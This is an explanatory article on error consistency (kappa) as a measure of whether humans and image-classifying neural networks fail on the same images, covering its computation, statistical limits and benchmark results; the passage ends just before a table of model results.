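# Error consistency between humans and neural networks on the same inputs

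## What it means for people and networks to err on the same inputs

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same items right and the same items wrong. An observer can be a person, an animal or a computer model. The items are usually images, but they can be any questions with right answers. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers use it to compare people with artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights.

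Suppose two observers each name the object correctly in 80 of 100 photographs. Despite their equal accuracy, they could match (both right or both wrong) on all 100 photographs if they fail on the same 20, or on only 60 if they have no failures in common. Some matches also occur by chance. Two observers whose errors are unrelated will both be right on about 64 photographs and both wrong on about 4, so they will match on about 68, more than observers with no failures in common. Error consistency (κ) measures agreement after correcting for chance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is an identical pattern of right and wrong answers.

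Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted the measure of error consistency from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between raters. They did so partly because people and networks both classify ordinary photographs almost perfectly, so accuracy can hardly distinguish them. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, also concluded that accuracy is a poor guide to similarity, since very different response patterns can give similar scores. How much this matters depends on what the network is for. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, ask readers to distinguish statistical tools from computational models. The owner of a tool that sorts photographs may need little beyond accuracy, but someone who proposes the same network as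 a model of human vision also needs to show that it fails as people do.

### The task and the models

In image classification, an observer picks a category for the object in an image. Networks are usually trained for this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested three networks trained on about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. Such a network assigns a probability to every category, and the category with the highest probability counts as its answer. People cannot practically choose among 1,000 categories, so Geirhos and colleagues used 16 broad ones in their experiments, such as car, dog and chair. To get a network's probability for "dog", they averaged its probabilities for all the dog breeds it had learned.

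Most of the early evidence concerns convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and Inception. A convolutional layer passes small filters, often about 3×3 pixels, over the image, using the same weights at every position. Neighbouring results are then typically pooled, so that later layers respond to larger areas and are less affected by small shifts. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights, working back from the last layer to the first.

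Vision transformers cut an image into square patches instead of sliding a filter across it. At each layer they combine information across all the patches, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer. A network's design is separate from its training data, and developers often train vision transformers on the same labelled photographs as convolutional networks.

Dual encoders, of which CLIP is the best known, are trained on images paired with captions. They turn each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. To classify a photograph, the tester supplies a phrase for each category and picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's. An autoregressive vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and a question and generates a text answer piece by piece. It can answer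 almost any question about the image, but the tester has to decide which answers count as "dog".

Training networks with language may affect how they compare with people. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on category-learning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while humans behaved more like networks trained to align images with language. That result is about how observers learn and generalise categories, so it does not show which images they get wrong.

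### Predicting the answer to a single stimulus

Geirhos and colleagues trace the idea of looking at single answers to the psychologist David Green, who wrote about the detection of sounds in 1964. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, had mostly analyzed averages. Green called such analysis "molar" and wanted a "molecular" psychophysics that would predict a person's response to each stimulus. A molar account of a listener gives the share of faint tones she detects, whereas a molecular account also has to predict which ones. Green expected accuracy to stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became more advanced.

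Hearing researchers took up the programme. *A profile analysis model* (Berg, 1992) described a trial-by-trial analysis of how a listener's responses depend on the sounds played. Unlike an overall score, this analysis estimates how much weight the listener places on each frequency component of a complex sound and how much internal noise disturbs the judgement.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a decision rule, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, from a strategy, which is the procedure that produces the mapping. Similar errors are not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same decision rule. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, use different procedures to sort a list but return the same result. Similarly, two observers could fail on exactly the same images for different reasons. One might fail on severely blurred images because blur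 removes fine texture, and the other because it removes sharp outlines.

Geirhos and colleagues hold that two observers who use the same strategy must make similar errors, so a κ of zero means their strategies differ. This assumes that the images cause the errors. Two people with identical visual systems who failed only when their attention lapsed at random would also have a κ near zero. If everyone tires towards the end of a session and sees the images in the same order, fatigue alone will make their errors coincide, which is why Geirhos and colleagues recommend a fresh random order for each participant. To check for random lapses, researchers can measure agreement between people on the same images. If people agree with one another well beyond chance, the images must be causing a good part of their errors, and lapses alone cannot explain a much lower κ between people and a network.

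### Three meanings of "alien"

Writers who call machine errors alien may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

When people and networks err on different inputs, the network may be failing on items people find easy. Kubilius and colleagues found quite a few pictures that every human participant recognised but a network got wrong.

They may mean that no person would give the network's wrong answer. In the same experiment, a network mistook a bee for a grasshopper, which at least has a similar shape. It also mistook a lion for a whistle, and Kubilius and colleagues could see no obvious reason why.

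Or they may mean that people cannot tell in advance where the network will fail. Wardle and Baker mention that a network can misclassify an image after changes so small that people barely notice them. Someone shown both versions would have no reason to expect different answers. To test this properly, researchers would have to ask people to predict the network's failures and then check the predictions.

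A network can easily have one of these properties without the others. It could fail on exactly the blurred photographs that defeat people, yet give answers that people wouldn't, such as calling a lion a whistle. Another network could fail on every photograph taken at night, which people handle well enough, and its users would learn within a day to expect those failures.

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. It measures the overlap between two sets of items, so it bears directly on whether networks fail where people succeed, but not on either of the other meanings. However, κ also falls when a network succeeds where people fail, so a low κ alone does not show that a network fails on easy items. Kubilius and colleagues found some pictures that the network got right and people got wrong, seemingly because the network had fewer names to choose from. The two kinds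 of mismatch therefore have to be counted separately.

### Comparisons before trial-by-trial measurement

Before 2020, researchers most often compared human and machine errors with confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a table of counts with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Suppose a person and a network see the same 20 images of dogs, and each labels five as cats and the rest as dogs. Their "dog" rows are identical, even if they mislabeled none of the same images. Unlike κ, the table shows which wrong answers an observer gives, but it doesn't show which images the observer got wrong.

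In 2016, Kubilius and colleagues came closer to comparing people and networks on single images. They took 61 everyday objects from a standard set of drawings and prepared each in colour, in greyscale and as a black silhouette. Ten people saw each version, for 100 milliseconds per picture, and typed a name from a list of 657. Three convolutional networks (CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) chose among only the 61 object names, and researchers still dispute how far such differences undermine a comparison. The networks named about 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15% without colour and by a further 30% on silhouettes, where it was about 20% below people's.

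Kubilius and colleagues compared the answers picture by picture by computing 1 − Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²/n, where xᵢ is the share of people who named picture i correctly, yᵢ is 1 or 0 for the network, and n is the number of pictures. On colour drawings, GoogLeNet was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. The consistency between any two networks was about .8 for each version of the drawings, and Kubilius and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks learn similar features.

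Geirhos and colleagues later pointed out that this number rises automatically as both observers become more accurate. For two networks, the formula gives the share of pictures on which they match. Two unrelated observers who are each right on 85% of the colour drawings would match on about 75% of them, so .8 is hardly remarkable. On silhouettes, where the networks' accuracy had dropped to roughly 35–45%, unrelated observers would match on only a little over half, so .8 is real evidence of shared errors.

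Averaging the human answers also discards information. If half the participants recognised a silhouette, the network incurs the same penalty of 0.25 whether it was right or wrong, so we can't use that silhouette to tell whom the network resembles. In a more reliable analysis, all three networks were more likely to name a silhouette correctly if more people had done so (for GoogLeNet, p = .011), which suggests that partly the same things make a silhouette hard for people and networks.

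Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, worked on a far larger scale. They rendered 24 objects from random viewpoints, with 100 images per object, and placed them on unrelated natural backgrounds so that the background gave no clue to the object. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the observer then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dog. The main human data were 927,296 trials from 1,472 people recruited online. Five macaques contributed another 836,117 trials, answering on touchscreens in their home cages for juice. For the networks, Rajalingham and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last layer of features before the output.

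They then compared patterns of difficulty at increasing resolution. The object-level pattern measures how hard zebras, for example, are to recognize in general or to tell from dogs. The image-level pattern measures how hard one picture of a zebra is compared with other pictures of zebras. This part used 240 images with about 1,400 human trials each. The score is a correlation with the pooled human pattern, adjusted for noise so that a perfect replica of the pool would have an expected score of 1.

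| Pattern compared with the human pool | Five other people, pooled | Five macaques, pooled | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each object | .97 | .90 | within or very close to the primate range |
| Difficulty of each pair of objects | .94 | .77 | above .8 |
| Difficulty of each image | .96 | .77 | .62 (Inception-v3) |
| Difficulty of each image against each alternative | .77 | .75 | .53 (Inception-v3) |

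The networks' behaviour was indistinguishable from that of primates at the level of objects, but not at the level of individual images. Rajalingham and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3, the most human-like network tested, match people more closely by using retina-like sampling of the image, different classifiers and further training on rendered images like the test ones, but none of these changes helped significantly. The networks' departures from human behaviour were not random, since networks with very different designs shared about 70% of the explainable variance in their departures, compared with 39% shared between Inception-v3 and the monkeys. Across designs, more accurate networks matched people better at the image level (r = .97), but that relation disappeared among the modified versions of Inception-v3.

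Later animal research makes the gap harder to attribute to something peculiar to humans. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports image-by-image correlations with people of .73 for marmosets and .77 for macaques, so both species find roughly the same images hard as people do.

The 2018 design largely avoids the problem of chance agreement, since a correlation between patterns of difficulty does not rise merely because both observers are accurate. However, a network for which every image was harder than it is for people, by the same amount, would still score 1. A larger limitation is that the design does not compare networks with individual people. Each of the 1,472 participants completed only about 150 trials, and Rajalingham and colleagues merged them into an "archetypal" human. They acknowledged that a network might not match this composite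 and still resemble some real person, but they could test this only indirectly, by pooling retrained copies of Inception-v3. The pooled copies still fell short at the image level. The human scores in the table are so high because they also come from pooled data, from five people with some 53,000 trials each. κ between two individuals who see each image once is much lower. Testing whether a network errs like any one person requires each participant to respond to every image.

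## Computing error consistency and judging how reliable it is

κ is easy to compute once a person and a model have responded to the same images, but judging the result takes more care. The two observers' accuracies limit the values κ can take, and a few images can change it substantially.

### From answers to κ

The two observers must answer exactly the same items, though not necessarily in the same order. The researcher marks every answer as right or wrong. Three steps remain:

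1. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong.
2. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match if their errors were independent. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong.
3. κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each classify 200 images, with these results:

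| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 125 | 35 | 160 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The person and the model are both right on 125 of the 200 images and both wrong on 25, so their observed agreement is 150/200 = 0.75. The person's accuracy is 0.8 and the model's is 0.7, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. κ is therefore (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.34. A negative κ would mean that the two match less often than expected by chance, which happens when each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

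Wrong labels can distort the coding of answers as right or wrong. If a photograph shows a dog in a car and its official label is "car", a person and a network that both answer "dog" appear to share an error. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) re-examined the undistorted photographs from earlier experiments and found ambiguous labels on at least 74 of the 788 that one or more participants had misclassified. Removing problematic images lowered the average κ between people only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40.

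The images also have to differ in difficulty, since otherwise only random lapses determine which answers are wrong, and κ stays near 0. Even with varied images, κ depends on the image set as much as on the observers. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer trained by the CLIP method. κ between the two networks was 0.0 on undistorted photographs from ImageNet's training set and 0.67 on photographs from its validation set, which developers hold back for testing, although each set had more than 1,000 images. Validation images are the safer choice because a network may have memorized the answers to particular training photographs. The choice hardly matters for images with strong noise or blur, where κ on one set is strongly correlated with κ on the other (r > 0.93).

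### How accuracy limits κ

In the worked example, the person is right on 20 more images than the model, so the two must differ on at least 20. Observed agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.9 here, so κ can be at most (0.9 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.74. Observed agreement must be at least |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, which is 0.5 here, so κ must be at least −0.32. The next table gives these limits for a person who is right on 80% of the images.

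| Model's accuracy | Expected agreement | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.32 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The model with 99% accuracy makes one error per 100 images. Even if the person also fails on that image, κ is only 0.08, because she fails on 19 other images that the model gets right. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a model's κ with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

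A large gap in the other direction has the same effect. When Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on line drawings in 2020, one participant named 89% of them correctly and ResNet-50 only 14%. With those accuracies, κ could not have exceeded 0.04, whichever drawings each got right. A κ near zero for this pair is almost entirely due to the accuracy gap, so we learn very little from it about whether the two find the same drawings hard.

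Before the 2020 paper was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer noticed this problem. The reviewer doubted that κ separates accuracy from strategy, because its size and spread both vary with expected agreement, and asked for tests on images where people and networks are about equally accurate. In their appendix, Geirhos and colleagues write that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

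The difference in accuracy, d, is enough to calculate a rough upper limit on κ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) proves that κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a difference of 0.1, the limit is 0.80, a little above the 0.74 in the worked example, because the formula assumes the pair of accuracies that allows the highest κ (45% and 55%). For a difference of 0.5, the limit is 0.2.

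### κ as a share of copied outcomes

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a hypothetical model that copies whether a person is right or wrong on some share c of the images. On the remaining images, it ignores the person and is right at a fixed rate. It isn't meant to describe how real models work. If the model and the person are equally accurate, κ equals c, so a κ of 0.34 would mean that the model copied 34% of the outcomes.

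If their accuracies differ, κ equals c multiplied by a mismatch factor:

f = (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the reference, the observer whose outcomes the other observer copies. With the person as reference, the worked example gives f = 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.84 and c = 0.34 / 0.84 = 0.41. The model behaves as if it copied her outcome on 41% of the images and was right on 63% of the rest, regardless of whether she was right on them.

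The copied share, c, also follows directly from the table of results. The model is right on 125 of the 160 images that the person got right (78%) and on 15 of the 40 that she got wrong (38%), and c is the difference, about 41 percentage points. With the model as the reference instead, f is 1.11 and c is 0.31. Because c depends on the choice of reference, while κ does not, a report of the copied share needs to name the reference.

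The factor is 1 if the reference observer is right on exactly half the images, however accurate the other observer is. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images on which people are right half the time. κ then equals the copied share for every model, and a model does not look less human merely because it is more accurate. The limits on κ and the copied share still apply. If people are right on half the images and a model on 99%, neither can exceed 0.02.

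### Perfect scores and rare errors

If one observer is right on every image and the other is not, observed and expected agreement both equal the second observer's accuracy, so κ is 0 whatever that accuracy is. If both are right on every image, expected agreement is 1 and κ is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The same problems arise with observers who are wrong on every image.

When both observers are nearly perfect, κ is defined but unstable. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann give the example of two observers who are both right on 96 images and both wrong on one, with each also making one error that the other doesn't. Their κ is 0.49, but adding a single image that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. If they had both been right on 49 images and both wrong on 49, again with one separate error each, κ would have been 0.96 and the extra image would have raised it by less than 0.001.

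They faced this problem in their own experiment, in which people and networks sorted photographs into eight categories. They added noise or blur to the images to produce enough errors, because the networks would have been right on 98.2–100% of clean ones. They also devised a check for instability, which counts how many of one observer's outcomes would have to change for κ to reach its highest possible value. Right and wrong answers are switched in pairs so that accuracy stays the same. They treated κ as unreliable if fewer than 10 outcomes would have to change. The count is 30 in the worked example and two in the 99-image example.

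### Intervals, significance tests and numbers of images

A different sample of 200 images would have given a different κ. To estimate how different, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw 200 images at random from the original 200, with replacement, and compute κ, keeping the person's and the model's outcomes for each image together. Some images appear several times in a draw and others not at all. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the κ values form the interval.

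For the worked example, the interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.48. With 400 images in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.44, and with 1,000, from about 0.28 to 0.41. Halving the width takes four times as many images. Klein and colleagues similarly found an interval about 0.2 wide at 400 trials when they used the copying model to simulate equally accurate observers with a true κ of 0.5. That width is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that earlier studies had reported. They have since used such intervals to re-examine published rankings of models.

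Their simulations also show that κ tends to come out too low when there are few trials and accuracies are near 0% or 100%, because some samples happen to contain no errors by one of the observers and so give a κ of 0. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the approximate formula for the interval in Cohen's original paper turned out to be wrong, and that many publications still use it.

The bootstrap as described resamples images but not participants, so in a study with only four or five people, a narrow interval doesn't guarantee that another four or five would have given the same result.

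To test whether κ differs from 0, Klein and colleagues simulate observers whose errors are unrelated. In each run, they draw a plausible accuracy for each observer, since the measured accuracies are estimates, then generate right and wrong answers at random and compute κ. The p-value is the share of runs in which κ is at least as far from 0 as the measured κ. For unrelated observers with the accuracies in the worked example, κ would fall outside ±0.13 only about one time in twenty, so the example's κ of 0.34 would be very unlikely if the errors were unrelated.

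This test establishes only that the errors are related, not that one model errs more like people than another does. To compare two models, the researcher should resample the same images for both and compute a confidence interval for the difference between their κ values.

Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. They also recommend that people be right half the time, which does not fit well with the 75% target. κ is easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but participants who get half the images wrong may lose motivation, which is why 75% is a common target in psychophysics. A thousand trials is a reasonable number when each takes only a few seconds. Participants in the eight-category experiment completed 5,760 in two sessions of about two hours.

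### One model and several people

When several people have seen the same images, a model's usual score is the average of its κ with each person. If the experiment includes several levels of a distortion such as blur, the researcher computes this score for each level and then averages the results. Pooling all the images first would raise κ simply because nearly everyone does worse on the most blurred ones.

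The human–human level is the same kind of average, taken over pairs of people. A model can exceed it, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out. For example, if half the images are easy and half are hard, each person might independently classify 90% of the easy images and 10% of the hard ones correctly. Two such people match on 82% of the images, and κ between them is 0.64. A model that gets every easy image right and every hard one wrong matches each person on 90% of the images, for a κ of 0.80. The model agrees with people better than they agree with each other because it makes no random errors.

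Some researchers compare the model with the group instead. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, computes κ once, against the human consensus on each item. In the imaginary experiment, the consensus of a large group would be right on the easy images and wrong on the hard ones, so one person would score 0.80 against it even though two people score only 0.64 with each other. A model's κ against the consensus should therefore be judged against the κ that individual people get when they are compared with the group. *HumanVQA* compares each participant with all the others and reports 0.63 and 0.51 in two conditions where people could take their time, while the best models reached about 0.4.

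*HumanVQA* also uses Landis and Koch's verbal scale, which labels a κ from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". These labels don't account for accuracy. If a person is 80% accurate and a model is 95% accurate, their κ can't exceed the "fair" range, whichever inputs they get wrong.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, compares the model with the share of people who got each item right. It uses another form of the same formula:

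κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance is positive if the model tends to succeed on the items that more people get right. For a single person, it is the share of items that the person and the model both get right minus p₁p₂. In the worked example, that is 0.625 − 0.56 = 0.065, and the formula again gives 0.34. Unlike a majority vote, this version keeps people's disagreements in the score. If everyone in the group is equally accurate, this version equals the average of the individual κ values.

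### Decision-margin consistency

Unlike standard vision networks, people do not always give the same answer when they see the same image again. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, repeated the 2020 line-drawing experiment online with 45 people and showed each drawing twice. κ averaged 0.54 between a person's first and second answers and 0.31 between different people. Even an exact replica of a participant, with the same amount of random noise, could be expected to reach a κ of only about 0.54 with that participant.

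The correlation between first and second answers was 0.55. Alvarez and Konkle square this figure and conclude that noise may account for up to 69% of the variance in single answers. That is probably too high, because the unsquared correlation between repeated measurements estimates the stable share of the variance, which would leave about 45% for noise.

Their alternative, decision-margin consistency, compares how hard each image is for the two observers, without reducing the answers to right and wrong. A network's decision margin is its score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one, divided by √2. A large positive margin means the image was easy for the network, a margin near zero means the decision was close, and a negative margin means the network got the image wrong. People's internal scores can't be measured directly, so the share of correct human answers to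 each image is used instead. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation between the network's margins and these human shares across all the images.

Like the correlations in the 2018 comparison of people, monkeys and networks, this correlation is unaffected by how hard the images are overall. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise. To get the human reference, Alvarez and Konkle split the participants into two halves and correlate the halves' average scores. Averages from half the group are noisier than averages from the whole group, so they adjust the correlation r upwards to 2r / (1 + r). They repeat this for every possible split.

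They applied the measure to three of the 2020 experiments, which used line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Agreement among people rose above agreement among networks, which had been higher under κ. Agreement between networks and people rose only a little. This suggests that noise in human answers had hidden part of the gap between people and networks.

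However, averaging also hides real differences between people, which the repeated experiment suggests are large. Single answers from two different people correlated at 0.33. Dividing by 0.55 to allow for noise gives about 0.6, well below the 1 we would expect if everyone found the same drawings hard. The human reference in decision-margin consistency therefore describes how well one group of people predicts another.

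The two approaches may still rank models similarly. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) also scores models by correlating their outputs with average human accuracy on each item, using split halves to allow for noise. Across its models, this score correlated strongly with κ (r = 0.941) and much less strongly with the models' accuracy (r = 0.484).

Measuring precisely how hard each image is for one person takes many trials. If someone has a 75% chance of recognising a certain image, it takes about 300 presentations to estimate that chance to within five percentage points. Averages over people become stable sooner, and in simulations by Alvarez and Konkle, 20 to 40 participants were enough for a highly consistent ordering of the images. They recommend showing every image at least twice, the minimum for estimating how noisy the answers are. However, repetition can affect the answers, since people may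 remember an image or get better with practice.

### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei use decision variable correlation to compare the internal quantities behind two observers' answers. In signal detection theory, an observer choosing between two categories forms an internal quantity, the decision variable, and picks one category if it exceeds a criterion. Two observers with closely matching decision variables may still give different answers because they set the criterion differently. Decision variable correlation measures how closely the variables match, regardless of where each observer sets the criterion.

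Qian and colleagues compare two observers using their internal activity. For a network, they use the last layer before the output scores. For a monkey, they use the recorded firing of neurons in V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects. They take two categories at a time, such as cars and chairs, reduce the activity to 25 dimensions, and find the axis that best separates the categories. An image's position on that axis is its decision variable. They then correlate the two observers' decision variables separately within each category, so the score depends on whether the same cars look chair-like to both, and average the results over all the categories and pairs.

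One way to correct for noise in the recordings is to split the neurons or network units into two halves and divide the correlation between observers by a measure of how well each observer's halves agree. Decision-margin consistency instead deals with noise in people's answers.

The recordings came from two macaques that passively viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The correlation was about 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to correlate less with the monkeys (r = −0.70). When Qian and colleagues trained simple classifiers to produce answers from the same activity, κ was also higher between the monkeys (0.22) than between monkeys and networks (0.13). A gap between primates and networks can therefore arise without a gap in accuracy. But the monkeys never chose a category,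 so we can't know from this experiment which images they would have got wrong.

The same study shows how much κ can depend on how a tester converts a network's output into an answer. On the 2020 line drawings, networks strongly favoured some of the 16 categories over others. Two observers with the same bias tend to be right together on the favoured categories and wrong together on the rest, which raises κ. In a simulation, Qian and colleagues found that a shared bias inflated κ but left decision variable correlation unchanged. They traced much of the networks' actual bias to averaging probabilities over fine categories such as dog breeds. When they instead trained a new classifier on each network's last layer, accuracy rose and κ between networks fell considerably. The new classifier tests what the network's features could support, whereas averaging stays closer to the answers the network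 was trained to give.

Decision variable correlation also has practical limits. The data here come from only about 100 neurons in each of two monkeys, and the method requires access to internal activity, which rules out most human participants and any model that returns only text. Part of the score may reflect simple properties of the pictures, since the raw pixels alone had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys.

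### Whether accuracy should count

Qian and colleagues treat κ's dependence on accuracy as a flaw. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann reply that a difference in accuracy is itself a difference in behaviour. They accept that κ is the wrong tool for comparing observers irrespective of accuracy, but doubt that a measure of behavioural similarity should ignore accuracy. Their doubt seems right if the question is whether a model could substitute for a person. A network that fails on most of the drawings a person names easily does not behave like that person, even if the drawings' order of difficulty is the same for both.

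A κ of 0.04 doesn't by itself show why consistency is low. The network might have failed on different images from the person, or it might have failed on all the images she got wrong and many more. Some statisticians have proposed rescaling κ to the range possible at the two accuracies, but the result is unreliable when that range is narrow. If the person scores 80% and the model 99% on 100 images, the model makes only one error. κ is at its maximum if she also gets that image wrong, and negative otherwise. It is safer to report both accuracies and the possible range alongside κ. In the worked example, the accuracies are 80% and 70%, and κ is 0.34 out of a possible 0.74, so unequal accuracy explains only part of the distance from 1.

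## Comparing people and networks on distorted images

People and networks make too few errors on ordinary photographs to give a stable κ. When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they included plain ImageNet photographs as a baseline, and both people and networks classified about 96% of them correctly. Researchers therefore usually distort the images by adding noise, blurring them, removing texture or making some other change that sets them apart from ordinary training photographs.

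Distortion also makes it harder for a network to succeed through shortcuts. A network can do well on photographs like its training images by relying on regularities that have little to do with the object, such as a category's usual background. Altering the image breaks some of these regularities. Geirhos and colleagues compare the approach to older neuroscience research, in which researchers learned what cells in the visual cortex respond to by showing simple, unnatural bars.

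However, few distortions hurt people and networks equally, and a large gap in accuracy limits κ.

### Line drawings, silhouettes and conflicting textures

The human answers in the 2020 study came from an earlier experiment with ten people. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then picked one of 16 categories. The experimenters had started from pictures of objects on a white background and altered them in three ways:

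- 1,280 cue-conflict images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Only the shape category counted as correct.
- 160 line drawings kept only the edges in the picture.
- 160 silhouettes showed the object's outline filled with black.

The answers to the plain photographs came from two people in another experiment. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet on all these images, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper ResNets and DenseNets.

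People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, but their agreement with networks was close to chance. On cue-conflict images, κ was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. On line drawings, κ between networks and people was also close to zero. In all three experiments, networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in how their layers connect and in how many layers they have (121 and 18).

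Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain. It is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its output back in and processes it again. It had set a record on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models partly by how well they predict the firing of neurons in the visual cortex. On cue-conflict images, its κ with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's and below AlexNet's 0.080. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Every pair of people agreed more with each other than any person agreed with CORnet-S.

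More accurate networks did not generally make more human-like errors. Accuracy on ImageNet explained only 0.1% of the variance in κ on cue-conflict images and 0.3% on line drawings. On silhouettes it explained 25%, with more accurate networks agreeing more with people. The p-value for silhouettes (about 10⁻¹¹) is too small, because the analysis treated 160 network-person pairs as independent although they involve the same 16 networks and ten people. On plain photographs the relation was negative, perhaps because the best networks made so few errors.

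Geirhos and colleagues concluded from these results that people and convolutional networks very likely use different strategies. The accuracies complicate that conclusion because they limit how high κ can be. The last column of the table gives the highest κ that ResNet-50 could have reached with a person of average accuracy.

| Images | People's average accuracy | Networks' accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
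|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 12–27% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14–38% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 24–56% | 54% | 0.55 |

On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's κ with people was 0.068, more than half the maximum its accuracy allowed. Even Inception-v3, the most accurate of the 16 networks on these images, could have reached only about 0.2, so no network could have come near the κ of 0.331 between people. Silhouettes are more informative because the maximum κ is much higher for them.

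CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each classified 18% of the cue-conflict images correctly, so κ between them could have taken almost any value. The observed κ of 0.711 is therefore strong evidence that they succeed and fail on the same images.

In their appendix, Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained partly or wholly on pictures with altered textures. This training increases a network's shape bias, which is how often it follows an object's shape when shape and texture point to different categories. As shape bias rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.195. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that relying on shape makes a network's errors more human-like. But a network that follows shape more often will usually also be more accurate on these images, because only the shape category counts as correct, and higher accuracy raises the limit on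 κ. The experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of more human-like errors.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 experiments and 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Their images, human answers and software became the model-vs-human benchmark, which researchers still use to score new networks.

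Five of the experiments each use a single kind of alteration. Three use the cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes from 2020, one uses sketches, and one uses photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The remaining 12 apply changes such as noise, blur, rotation, false colours or reduced contrast, mostly at several strengths. An earlier study measured people's accuracy on these 12, but it showed different images to different people, so nobody could compute κ from its data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore collected new answers from four people per experiment. The full benchmark contains 85,120 answers from 90 people. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a backward mask, a noise pattern that limits further visual processing of the image.

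The software scores a model by averaging its κ over people, then over the strengths of each distortion, and finally over the 17 experiments. Every experiment has the same weight, so the 160 silhouettes count as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images. The software leaves out the easiest level of each graded distortion, which barely differs from an ordinary photograph, and any level at which people were right less than 20% of the time. With 16 categories, guessing gives about 6% accuracy, and people who are mostly guessing have no stable pattern of errors for a model to match.

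The benchmark's overall ranking averages a model's ranks on κ, on observed agreement and on how closely its accuracy matches people's. The model SWSL came second overall but only seventh on κ. The κ column is therefore better evidence about shared errors than the overall ranking.

### What "partial success" meant

By 2021, the best networks had matched people's accuracy, but they still tended to get different images wrong. The table shows some of the 52 models. The figures for people come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, which used the same benchmark.

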